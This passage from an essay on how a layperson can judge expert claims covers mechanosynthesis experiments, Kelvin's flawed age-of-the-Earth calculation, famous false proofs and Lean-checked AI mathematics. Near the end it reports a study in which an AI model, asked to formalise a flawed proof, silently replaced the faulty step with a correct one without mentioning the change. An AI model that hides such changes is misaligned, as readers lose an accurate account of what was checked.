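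The same tool placed carbon pairs 93% of the time on prepared sites but only 54% on bare silicon, where it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues could aim for a chosen pattern for only about five operations in a row. Covering the surface with hydrogen leaves the carbon pair fewer places to go. The effect of the site is encouraging for Drexler because a designer can choose the site, but it also means each new reaction may need its own preparation.

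To remove silicon reliably, Blue and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool never left its carbon pair behind, and it pulled out silicon on all 163 attempts. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. The tool also sometimes knocked a neighbouring atom loose, so removing silicon every time would not guarantee a perfect pattern.

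A careful reader couldn't have predicted these results by comparing bond strengths. When the tool places a carbon pair, the bond between germanium and carbon has to break before the new bond between carbon and silicon does. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively, so the bond that has to break seems very slightly stronger. Yet in the experiments it nearly always broke first. At the Nottingham debate, John Storrs-Hall, who was developing software to simulate molecular machines, said he wouldn't trust his life to the software until experiments had verified it. The same caution seems right for the 2003 calculations, whichever side they supported.

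#### Did they make what they think they made?

Because the microscope doesn't show which atoms are carbon and which are silicon, the team identifies each structure by comparing its picture with simulations and by watching how the tool's own pictures change after a reaction. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, checked the identification by making carbon pairs another way, using electrons from a metal tip to strip the hydrogen from small molecules already on the silicon. The products had the same three shapes that Blue and colleagues saw, and voltage pulses could turn one shape into another, as we would expect if all three were carbon pairs.

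This is good evidence, but it comes from the same company. CBN hopes to sell the technology, has filed patents and doesn't publish its underlying data, though it will consider requests from academics. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary for readers interested in preserving the dead for future revival, lists independent replication among the open questions. The papers report the 54% and 84% results as plainly as the better ones, which is somewhat reassuring, but results from a second laboratory would reassure the accountant much more.

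### A hundred steps in a row

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance that a hundred steps all succeed is:

0.93¹⁰⁰ = 0.0007

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance that a hundred steps in a row all succeed is about one in 1,400. Cowie and colleagues give a range of 89% to 96% for the success rate per step, which puts the chance between about one in 115,000 and one in 59.

Short sequences succeed much more often. The four steps that produce two four-carbon chains side by side have a combined success rate of about 70%. Cowie and colleagues also placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. With a 93% success rate per step, the whole sequence would work about half the time without correction.

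Longer sequences depend on finding and repairing mistakes. If the team could repair nine failures in ten, each step would in effect succeed 99.3% of the time, and a hundred steps would succeed about half the time. Repairing 99 in 100 would raise that to 93%. But a part with a million placements can have only about one uncorrected failure per ten million placements, so at the present failure rate the team could miss only about one failure in 700,000.

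Finding mistakes seems easier than repairing them, since the team already takes a picture after every attempt. Work on repair has barely begun. Blue and colleagues removed a silicon atom that an earlier step had left loose, and they call this a preliminary form of error correction. The most common identified failure in placing carbon was that the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site, which happened in 9 of 351 attempts. For misplaced carbon pairs, MacLean and colleagues suggest that switching the pair's shape with voltage might one day correct some of the errors.

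### Scoring Drexler's claim

The experiments provide much more evidence on some parts of Drexler's proposal than on others. In this table, "not shown" means that experiments so far fall well short of what he proposed, and "untested" means that no one has tried it in these experiments.

| Part of the claim | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making bonds by positioning molecules | Shown | Carbon bonds to silicon and to other carbon at chosen sites |
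| Releasing a fragment from the tool | Shown for carbon pairs | 327 of 351 attempts on prepared sites gave the intended result |
| Building stiff solid parts | Not shown | The longest carbon chain has four atoms |
| A million operations a second | Not shown | The team stops for a picture after every approach |
| Working at room temperature | Untested | The warmest operation so far was at 77 K (−196 °C) |
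| Factories that make more factories | Untested | Chemists make the tools in flasks, and each places one carbon pair |
| Low cost | Untested | There is no product to price |

At one placement a minute, a single microscope would need almost two years to make the million placements that one of Drexler's devices would make in a second. Using more microscopes would increase total output, but a factory also needs each device to be fast, small and able to work without a person deciding what to do next.

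Building at room temperature may be difficult for two reasons. The formula for a springy arm implies that its tip will shake almost nine times as far at room temperature as at 4 K. Heat can also rearrange what the team has built. The carbon structures stayed intact for days or weeks, but only in extreme cold. A stiffer arm would shake less, but it wouldn't stop atoms on the surface from moving.

### Scoring the critics

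| Objection | Score |
|---|---|
| Smalley: each atom near the reaction needs its own arm | Shown to be wrong |
| Smalley: the tool often can't let go | Wrong for carbon pairs on the germanium tool, right for the carbon one |
| Smalley: precise chemistry of this kind needs a liquid | Wrong for these reactions |
| Smalley: few reactions will be reliable enough | Still open |
| Jones: vital components are "black boxes" | Still right about most of the factory |
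| Jones: surface forces and thermal motion will cause serious trouble in ordinary conditions | Untested |
| Jones: building it will be much harder than supporters think | Right so far |

Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental barriers. That conclusion is fair and is enough to refute Smalley's "never". The two versions of the tool illustrate it, since one releases its carbon pair and the other keeps it. But Smalley's list of reliable reactions is still short. It now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon pairs. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that CBN will next try carbon pairs that carry hydrogen, which it would also have to orient correctly. Nobody knows how long the list must be for a factory, or whether it will ever be long enough.

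Jones's claims have held up better than those of either side in 2003. At the Nottingham debate, he said he could imagine the technology working in an ultrahigh vacuum at three kelvin, which is very close to the conditions CBN used. He doubted that it could work in contact with the outside world, where stray molecules would start unwanted reactions, and no experiment has yet tested this. He was also right about timing. Phoenix's organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had called a working fabricator plausible within a decade, and Jones thought this highly implausible even if all the science were already understood.

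### What the reader of 1992 got right

A machine can make chosen bonds by pushing molecules together. A reader who believed this after finishing *Nanosystems* in 1992 was right, and someone who deferred to Smalley on the point was wrong, despite Smalley's Nobel Prize.

If she also believed in the factory, she doesn't yet know whether she was right. The experiments should raise her confidence in it only modestly, because the first steps could easily have worked even if the factory is impossible. Suppose they were certain to work if the factory is possible and had a 60% chance of working if it isn't. Their success would then raise a 10% probability that the factory is possible to about 16%. That is a larger gain than the accountant got from her winter of reading, but far smaller than the experiments' success might suggest. *Frontiers of Longevity Science* presents CBN's results as settling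 the question of feasibility, but they settle it only for the individual operations.

The largest unknown is still how to get from a few atoms on cold silicon to a machine that makes useful things. CBN began with hard surfaces in a vacuum, so its results provide little evidence about the route Drexler preferred, through soft machines in water. Moriarty complained in 2005 that even *Nanosystems* had no strategy for getting beyond the first stage of building with diamond. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led, the first comprehensive plan for reaching a working factory by experiment was published in 2025.

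## Kelvin's age of the Earth: a correct calculation from a false premise

The question of Drexler's factory is still open, but we know that Lord Kelvin was wrong about the age of the Earth. He was one of the most respected physicists of the nineteenth century, and his calculation was correct, but his answer was too low by a factor of almost fifty.

In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, tried to work out when the Earth became solid. Rock gets hotter with depth wherever anyone has dug far enough, so heat must be flowing out of the Earth. Kelvin inferred that the Earth had once been molten and had been cooling ever since, and that he could calculate for how long from the rate at which temperature now rises with depth.

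### The calculation

In American Scientist (2007), the earth scientists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter compare the method to finding a roast turkey in a freezer. After five minutes, only the outer centimetre has cooled, and the temperature rises by about 20 °C for each millimetre below the skin. After 20 minutes, two centimetres have cooled and the temperature rises by 10 °C per millimetre. If you measure a rise of 5 °C per millimetre, you can work out that the turkey has been there for 80 minutes.

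Kelvin used the same mathematics, which came from Joseph Fourier. He assumed that the Earth began at one temperature throughout and that heat left it only by conduction, passing through rock that stayed where it was. The time since cooling began is then:

t = T² / (πκG²)

Here T is how much hotter than its surface the Earth was at the start, and G is how fast the temperature now rises with depth near the surface. The thermal diffusivity, κ, measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T as 7,000 °F (about 3,900 °C), a common estimate for melting rock. He took G as 1 °F per 50 feet and κ as 400 square feet a year, from measurements near Edinburgh:

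t = 7,000² / (π × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 97 million years

Kelvin rounded slightly differently and got 98 million. He knew that his inputs were uncertain, and because T and G are squared, the answer is sensitive to them:

| Starting temperature | Rise with depth | Age from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3,900 °C | 1 °F per 50 feet | 97 million years |
| 5,500 °C | 1 °F per 50 feet | 199 million years |
| 1,300 °C | 1 °F per 50 feet | 11 million years |
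| 3,900 °C | 1 °F per 110 feet (lowest measured) | 472 million years |
| 3,900 °C | 1 °F per 15 feet (highest measured) | 9 million years |

Kelvin concluded that the Earth had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. Geologists now put its age at about 4.5 billion years. No reasonable inputs to his calculation give that answer. To reach it with Kelvin's other values, the Earth would have had to start at about 26,000 °C. According to American Scientist, even today's best values give only 24 to 96 million years.

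### What a careful reader would have found

Suppose the accountant had lived in the 1880s and spent her winter rechecking every line of Kelvin's paper. She would have found no mistake in the mathematics and seen that he had already answered the obvious objections.

The formula treats the Earth's surface as flat, but Kelvin showed that even after a billion years the cooling would reach less than 600 miles down, so the curve of the Earth hardly matters. The formula also assumes that the surface cooled instantly. Kelvin argued that lava forms a crust cool enough to walk on within weeks at most. He admitted that nobody knew how well very hot rock conducts heat, and widened his range for the Earth's age to allow for this.

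*Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (Burchfield 1975) reports that schoolboys repeated the calculation as an exercise for thirty years. Better-qualified readers also missed the false premise. In 1890 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, called the calculation's assumptions, data and mathematics perfectly sound.

Kelvin also had a separate argument based on the Sun. He knew of only one plausible source for its heat, the energy released when gravity pulled its matter together, and this could have kept it shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. The two results agreed, which understandably made him more confident. We now know both were wrong, for different reasons.

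### The premise that failed

The false premise was that heat crosses the Earth's interior only by conduction. Convection, in which hot fluid rises and cold fluid sinks, can carry heat much faster. Kelvin discussed convection in the same paper, but he thought the Earth had become solid before its surface began to cool. Experiments suggested that molten rock shrinks by about 20% when it freezes, so any early crust would have sunk. Kelvin had also concluded from the tides that the Earth as a whole was more rigid than glass, and probably than steel.

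Perry re-examined the premises in 1894, after Lord Salisbury, a former prime minister, used Kelvin's estimate to argue against natural selection. Perry tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published his criticism in *Nature* in January 1895. He wrote that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", so he questioned the conditions Kelvin had assumed.

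In Kelvin's model, the cold outer layer keeps getting thicker, so the rise in temperature with depth becomes more gradual. Perry saw that this would not happen if heat moved easily through the interior, because fresh heat would keep arriving just below the surface. Suppose the outer 50 kilometres are stiff and everything below is well mixed. We can estimate the Earth's age by comparing the heat stored inside with the rate at which it leaks through this lid:

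t ≈ (RL / 3κ) × ln(T / GL)

R is the Earth's radius, L is the thickness of the lid, and ln is the natural logarithm. With Kelvin's values for T, G and κ, the answer is about 2.2 billion years, more than twenty times his result. American Scientist reports that Perry's model fits any age up to two or three billion years, and that computer models of convection have since confirmed his reasoning.

Kelvin was right that the Earth is rigid when the tides pull on it for a few hours. Perry answered that rock might still flow over much longer periods. He pointed out that passages in mines slowly close up, and that "10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great". Kelvin should have found this easy to imagine. One of his favourite demonstrations used a layer of shoemaker's wax, which looks solid, with corks beneath it and bullets on top. After a year the bullets had sunk through the wax and the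 corks had risen.

Kelvin at first conceded to Perry that underground heat alone might allow 4 billion years, but insisted that the Sun still limited the Earth's age to tens of millions. He then tested the part of Perry's case that he could measure in a laboratory, the suggestion that rock conducts heat better when hotter. In Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895), he reported that it apparently does not, and he did not discuss convection.

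By then he had better data on melting rock. One common type of rock was completely liquid at 1,300 °C, far below the 3,900 °C he had assumed in order not to underestimate the Earth's age. After allowing for the effect of pressure on melting, he accepted the American geologist Clarence King's estimate of about 24 million years. In 1897 he put the age at between 20 and 40 million years, probably nearer 20. His estimate had become less accurate even though his data had improved, because he was using the data in the wrong model.

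### Why radioactivity is the wrong explanation

Most accounts say Kelvin went wrong because he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Physicists measured this heat in 1903, and Ernest Rutherford used it the next year to argue for a greater age, with Kelvin in the audience. Burchfield writes that radioactivity destroyed the basis of Kelvin's calculations. Ord and colleagues, citing Burchfield's book, use Kelvin's argument as an example of one that failed because its background theory was incomplete.

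England, Molnar and Richter show that adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes the answer. Radioactive decay supplies about half of the heat now leaving the Earth, but its sources are spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, about 5% of the mantle's volume. The rest of the radioactive heat would still be deep inside, and it matters in the real Earth because convection brings it up.

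Kelvin was wrong about the Earth because his model left out convection in the interior, and physicists already understood convection. A critic in 1862 who knew only the physics of the time could have warned a novice that the interior might flow, although nobody could have warned her about radioactivity. Kelvin's mistake about the Sun, by contrast, is explained by a source of energy that was still undiscovered, nuclear fusion.

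### What a novice could have used in the 1880s

The accountant could have asked geologists, who had their own ways of estimating the Earth's age. T. Mellard Reade, an architect and amateur geologist, compared the thickness of the world's sedimentary rock with the rate at which rivers carry material to the sea. In the late 1870s he got 526 million years, and then 600 million. But the geologist John Phillips had used a similar method to get between 38 and 96 million years, and many geologists were content with Kelvin's 100 million.

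Some of that agreement came from Kelvin. In 1893 Reade cut his estimate to 95 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when fossils become common. He was pleased that it was close to the 100 million years given by Archibald Geikie, a leading geologist. But Burchfield points out that Geikie had taken his figure from Kelvin. A novice who counted Geikie as independent support would have made the mistake Goldman warns about.

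So the geologists could have given her good reason to reject the lowest physical estimates, such as the 10 million years favoured by Kelvin's friend P. G. Tait, but much weaker reason to believe in billions of years. She would have learned more from people who had questioned Kelvin's premises:

- In 1877 James Croll, who studied past climates, wrote that physicists' failure to think of another source for the Sun's heat didn't prove there was none.
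- In 1878 Reade showed that small changes to Kelvin's assumed conditions could give ages from 25 million to 1.6 billion years.
- In 1881 the clergyman and geophysicist Osmond Fisher argued that a thin crust lay over a layer that could flow, in which case Kelvin's limit would not hold.
- In 1889 the astronomer Robert Woodward rejected three of the four assumptions behind the cooling argument and thought the odds were against it.

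Fisher came close to making Perry's objection fourteen years before Perry did. The accountant couldn't have judged Fisher's mathematics, but she could have learned that competent people disputed the claim that the Earth was solid.

Kelvin had also published a warning himself. In an 1862 article on the Sun, he predicted that its heat would not last many million years longer unless there were "sources now unknown to us". He was writing about the future, but an unknown source could also have kept the Sun hot for longer in the past. A novice who took this warning seriously would have been right to doubt his limit, although the warning pointed to the flaw in his argument about the Sun, not the one about the Earth.

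She could have roughly allowed for this. The cooling argument assumes that the Earth is rigid, has the same properties throughout, and contains no unknown source of heat. If she had given each premise an independent 80% chance of being true, there would have been a 51% chance that all three were true. If she had also thought there was a 50% chance that the Earth was more than 400 million years old if at least one premise was false, she should have given such an age a probability of about 24%. Someone who had only rechecked the calculation might have put that probability near zero.

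### When the more exact argument is wrong

Kelvin's calculation was much more exact than anything the geologists could offer, which is partly why so many of them deferred to him. But it showed only how old the Earth would be if his assumptions about it were true. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin made this objection in 1899. His *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* warned against an "elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises", and asked whether an "uninstructed layman" could safely rely on such figures. Chamberlin doubted a different premise from the one that failed, namely that the Earth had ever been entirely molten, but his warning applies equally to both.

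When two fields reach incompatible conclusions, at least one of them has made a mistake. Nobody could find one in Kelvin's steps, so his premises were a sensible place to look. By 1892 Geikie was sure the physicists' argument contained a flaw, though he admitted he couldn't say where. Phoenix would have called this unscientific, since Geikie named no specific error. Geikie was right, but his evidence didn't guarantee it, because the geologists' own premises were shaky too.

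It also helps to ask which field can best judge each premise. The calculation was a matter for physicists, but geologists were at least as qualified to judge whether rock flows over millions of years. They had seen folded strata and thought mountains floated on something denser. Fisher complained that physicists chose assumptions to suit their mathematics and then told geologists "to disbelieve the evidence of their senses". In 1867 Kelvin had told the geologist Andrew Ramsay that he could follow the physicists' reasoning if he gave his mind to it. That was good advice, but Ramsay could not have learned from the reasoning whether the Earth's interior could flow.

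A plausibility check mostly tests the steps of an argument, and even in those steps a reader may miss an unwarranted assumption, as readers of one of John von Neumann's proofs did. To test a premise, she usually needs evidence from outside the text. Kelvin's paper states that the Earth is solid, but nothing in it shows that solid rock can flow. When more false claims fail in this way, v (the share of false claims whose fault is visible in the text) is lower, and she learns less when a claim passes the check.

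The accountant can still have the premises checked by listing what each calculation in her book assumes, stated or not, and asking someone who works on that subject whether the assumptions are true. For Kelvin's paper, she could have asked a geologist what a hundred million years of pressure does to solid rock.

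## Mathematical proofs whose errors went unseen for years

Nobody could have learned from Kelvin's paper that solid rock flows. A mathematical proof should be easier to check, because the text is supposed to contain everything a reader needs. Almost every false proof has its fault on the page, so v in the formula for the plausibility check is close to 1. The value of a pass then depends on d, the chance that a reader notices the fault. In some famous cases, capable readers took more than ten years to notice it.

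### Kempe's colour swaps

In 1879 the London barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour.

Kempe imagined the smallest map that needs a fifth colour. He removed a country with five or fewer neighbours, which every map has. The remaining map was smaller, so four colours were enough for it. He then put the country back and looked for a colour that none of its neighbours had. If the neighbours used all four colours, he had to free one by recolouring part of the map.

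He did this by swapping colours along what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. A red–green chain consists of all the red and green countries you can reach from one starting country without entering a blue or yellow one. If you turn its red countries green and its green countries red, the map is still properly coloured, as *Brooks' Theorem and Beyond* (2014) explains. This works because every country bordering the chain is blue or yellow.

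Kempe's proof correctly handles a country with four neighbours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in order around it. Kempe looked at the red–green chain that starts at the red neighbour. If it doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping its colours turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the country in the middle. If it does reach the green neighbour, the chain and the middle country form a closed ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No blue–yellow chain can cross that ring, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue.

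With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Say that the neighbours are blue, red, green, yellow and red, in order. In the hard case, a blue–green chain joins the blue neighbour to the green one, and a blue–yellow chain joins the blue neighbour to the yellow one. Kempe then made two swaps:

1. The blue–green chain separates the red neighbour between blue and green from the yellow neighbour. He swapped red and yellow on the chain starting at that red neighbour, which turned it yellow.
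2. The blue–yellow chain separates the other red neighbour from the green neighbour. He swapped red and green on the chain starting there, which turned it green.
3. No neighbour was red any longer, so he coloured the middle country red.

Either swap is safe by itself, but the two can interfere. The blue–green and blue–yellow chains may cross at a blue country, and then a yellow country in the first swap can border a green country in the second. Both turn red, so two neighbouring countries end up the same colour.

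Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem had competent readers. William Story, an editor at the journal that published it, added a note improving it. P. G. Tait published a different proof in 1880, which was also flawed. A novice who saw two independent proofs would have felt quite confident that the theorem had been proved.

The error probably survived because so much of Kempe's argument is sound. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) calls it "an interesting wrong proof" and notes that later mathematicians have reused some of its lemmas. A reader who had just checked the case of four neighbours would have seen the same trick used twice with five, and might not have checked whether one swap could interfere with the other. People also expected the conclusion to be true.

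Percy Heawood, a mathematician at Durham, exposed the error in 1890 by drawing a map on which the two swaps interfere with each other. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out that his map was not a counterexample to the theorem. The map can be coloured with four colours, but Kempe's method doesn't produce such a colouring. Heawood used the sound part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kempe acknowledged the mistake and said he couldn't repair it, so he was not a crank by Baez's test.

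In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. Someone who believed Kempe in 1880 was right about the theorem, but for a bad reason. After seeing Heawood's map, she should have gone back to the probability she gave the theorem before reading Kempe, but she had little reason to go lower, because people often publish bad proofs of true theorems.

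### Von Neumann's rule about sums

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles also have properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann offered a proof that no such properties could be added to the theory as it stood. His derivation was valid, but it relied on a questionable assumption about sums.

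An electron has a property called spin, which physicists can measure along any direction. In suitable units the result is always +1 or −1. For two directions at right angles, x and y, quantum mechanics also defines a quantity that is the sum of the x spin and the y spin. To measure it, an experimenter measures the spin along the direction halfway between x and y and multiplies the result by √2.

| Quantity | Possible values |
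|---|---|
| Spin along x | +1 or −1 |
| Spin along y | +1 or −1 |
| The two values added together | +2, 0 or −2 |
| The sum, measured directly | +1.414 or −1.414 |

The bottom two rows agree on average, though never for a single electron. Suppose a physicist prepares many electrons so that the sum always comes out as +1.414. If she measures the x spin of some of them, she gets +1 about 85% of the time, for an average of 0.707. The y spins of the others also average 0.707, and the two averages add up to 1.414.

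Von Neumann assumed that averages add up like this in any group of particles. They do in every group that quantum mechanics describes, but he also applied the rule to imaginary groups in which hidden variables fix every result. All the particles in such a group give the same value, so the average is that value. The rule then requires ±1 plus ±1 to equal ±1.414, which is impossible, so he ruled these groups out.

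Mermin (1993) argues in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* that there is no reason to require this. Nobody can measure both spins of one electron at the same time, and measuring their sum takes another experiment. A hidden-variables theory has to get the averages right only after the imaginary groups are mixed together. In 1966 the physicist John Bell explained the fault and gave a simple hidden-variables model for this case.

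#### Who noticed

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had made the same criticism in 1935. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with this assumption", and that it is not self-evident for quantities that can't be measured together. Her criticism filled about three small-print pages of a long essay in a philosophical series. Mermin says physicists seem to have entirely ignored it. Bell didn't know of it, and it stayed obscure until the historian Max Jammer drew attention to it in 1974. Bell's own paper was delayed because the manuscript lay in a drawer at the journal's offices for over a year.

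Physicists cited the proof for decades, but Mermin wonders whether those who relied on it, or the students they discouraged with it, ever studied it. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes the proof's wide acceptance to von Neumann's reputation. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, suggests that Hermann also remained obscure because she didn't argue in a way likely to interest physicists.

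This case weakens the argument that someone would have pointed out a fatal error by now. Hermann, a qualified reader, found the error within three years and published it, but most of the people who needed to know didn't hear about it. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variables theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Anyone who knew of it could tell, without reading Hermann or knowing which step had failed, that the usual reading of von Neumann's proof had to be wrong.

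#### The case for von Neumann

Dieks, building on work by the philosopher Jeffrey Bub, thinks that Hermann and Bell misread the proof. On his account, von Neumann showed only that hidden variables can't fit into the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics, in which operators on a Hilbert space represent physical quantities. Von Neumann even wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. On this reading, his rule about averages merely defines the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together, so it can't be a false assumption.

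In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already supply a definition, because we can add the two operators. The rule about averages is then a further claim, which may fail for the imaginary groups without contradicting ordinary quantum mechanics. They think von Neumann overlooked this possibility when he wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a different kind of description to be possible.

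Mermin and Schack seem right about the logic, although Dieks shows that von Neumann was more careful than his reputation suggests. Either way, people who cited the proof as showing that hidden variables are impossible claimed more than it proves. They needed to compare what the theorem establishes with what others said it established, because checking every line of the proof wouldn't have revealed their mistake.

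### Voevodsky's two papers

Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. About a decade earlier, he and Mikhail Kapranov had published a theorem about using algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids to describe the shapes of spaces. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued in a paper that their main result couldn't be true.

Voevodsky (2014), in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, recalled that he and Kapranov had considered an objection similar to Simpson's counterexample and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. He gave two reasons why the error had lasted so long. Simpson couldn't say where the proof went wrong, so nobody knew which paper contained the mistake. And by 1998 both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but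 none challenged the two men.

An outsider would have found this hard to interpret. She could have learned of the published counterexample, which was good evidence against the theorem, but she would have had to wait fifteen years for a verdict from the field. Whether and how specialists used the theorem was a better guide than their statements about it.

The other error was in a paper Voevodsky wrote alone. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the subject in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

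Voevodsky wrote that when a trusted author gives a technical argument that is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, it "is hardly ever checked in detail". A simple calculation supports this. If 20 people had read the paper, each with an independent 30% chance of noticing the error (roughly the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found planted ones), the chance of all 20 missing it would be less than one in a thousand. With a 5% chance each, it would be 36%. So either the readers' detection rates were far lower than those of medical reviewers, or most of them weren't checking that lemma. A lay reader who hears that experts have "studied" a proof should ask whether any of them went through it as Deligne did.

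### Proof checkers

The experience frightened Voevodsky, and he decided that mathematicians needed computers to check their proofs. SciLogs' *Voevodsky and Proof Assistants* describes his worry that hurried research was filling mathematics with flaws nobody knew about.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Doing this by hand would take far too long, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and the program either accepts every step or rejects the proof. Users can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

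Until recently, a formal proof could take years of work. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, containing 13 million lines of code, in 11 days.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which states roughly that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even if a poor approximate answer is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate, although humans had so far understood hardly any of the released proofs.

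Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. She complained of irrelevant citations, and of earlier work used with no explanation of how it got around known impossibility results. Aaronson had once taught readers that such faults were among the signs of a wrong proof. Readers using those signs would have suspected this correct paper but not Kempe's flawed one, which was clear and well organised.

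#### What a reader still has to check

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains how to judge claims that Lean has checked a theorem. A reader should first ask whether the formal statement matches the English one. The post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

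In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a meaningful statement but never accept a proof of it. The more worrying mistake is a statement that is true and provable but weaker than the one in the paper.

The accountant could have caught the problem with zero, but many statements are much harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

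Sometimes the Lean code leaves out the main result. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, comes with a formal proof of only one of its corollaries. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, believes the same is true of OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which concerns the same kind of question as Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

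Somebody also has to run the code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could confirm that the proof worked only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has had a bug that could affect its reliability and, according to Xena, may have others.

Even so, the reader's task is much smaller than checking the proof. OpenAI had released ten other results with Lean certificates in the summer. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that anyone checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. The accountant still couldn't read the statements, but she could ask a mathematician a precise question that might take an afternoon to answer.

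A positive answer would be far stronger evidence than any human reading. Suppose she gives a surprising theorem a 1% chance of being true, and that only one false theorem in a thousand would pass, because of an unnoticed misstatement or a bug. If true theorems always pass, the formal proof raises her probability to 91%. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a surprising result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which underpins many claims about which problems computers can't solve quickly. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the Lean version is public.

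#### The written proof may still be wrong

Lean checks only the formal proof, which may differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x to 0 shows the mistake, because it gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

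The four-colour theorem is true and has had a formal proof for years, so an AI system asked to formalise Kempe's paper could return a valid proof by another route and leave his error undiscovered.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to use that lemma, but not to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

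### Why engineers have no equivalent

Engineers use proof checkers for software and chip designs, which they can describe completely in formal language. A checker can show that a chip's design multiplies correctly, but not that the factory followed the design or that the finished chip won't overheat.

Most of the claims in *Nanosystems* are about matter. Lean could verify a theorem about how far a springy arm shakes if it has a given stiffness, but no proof can establish that a real diamond arm has that stiffness, or that the atoms around the building site stay where they are. Lean could also have verified Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age, with the false assumption that heat crosses the Earth only by conduction stated as a condition.

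Chemists also can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for most molecules, so they use approximations that have worked well on similar ones. A formal proof would need a guaranteed limit on the approximation's error, and for a new reaction there usually isn't one.

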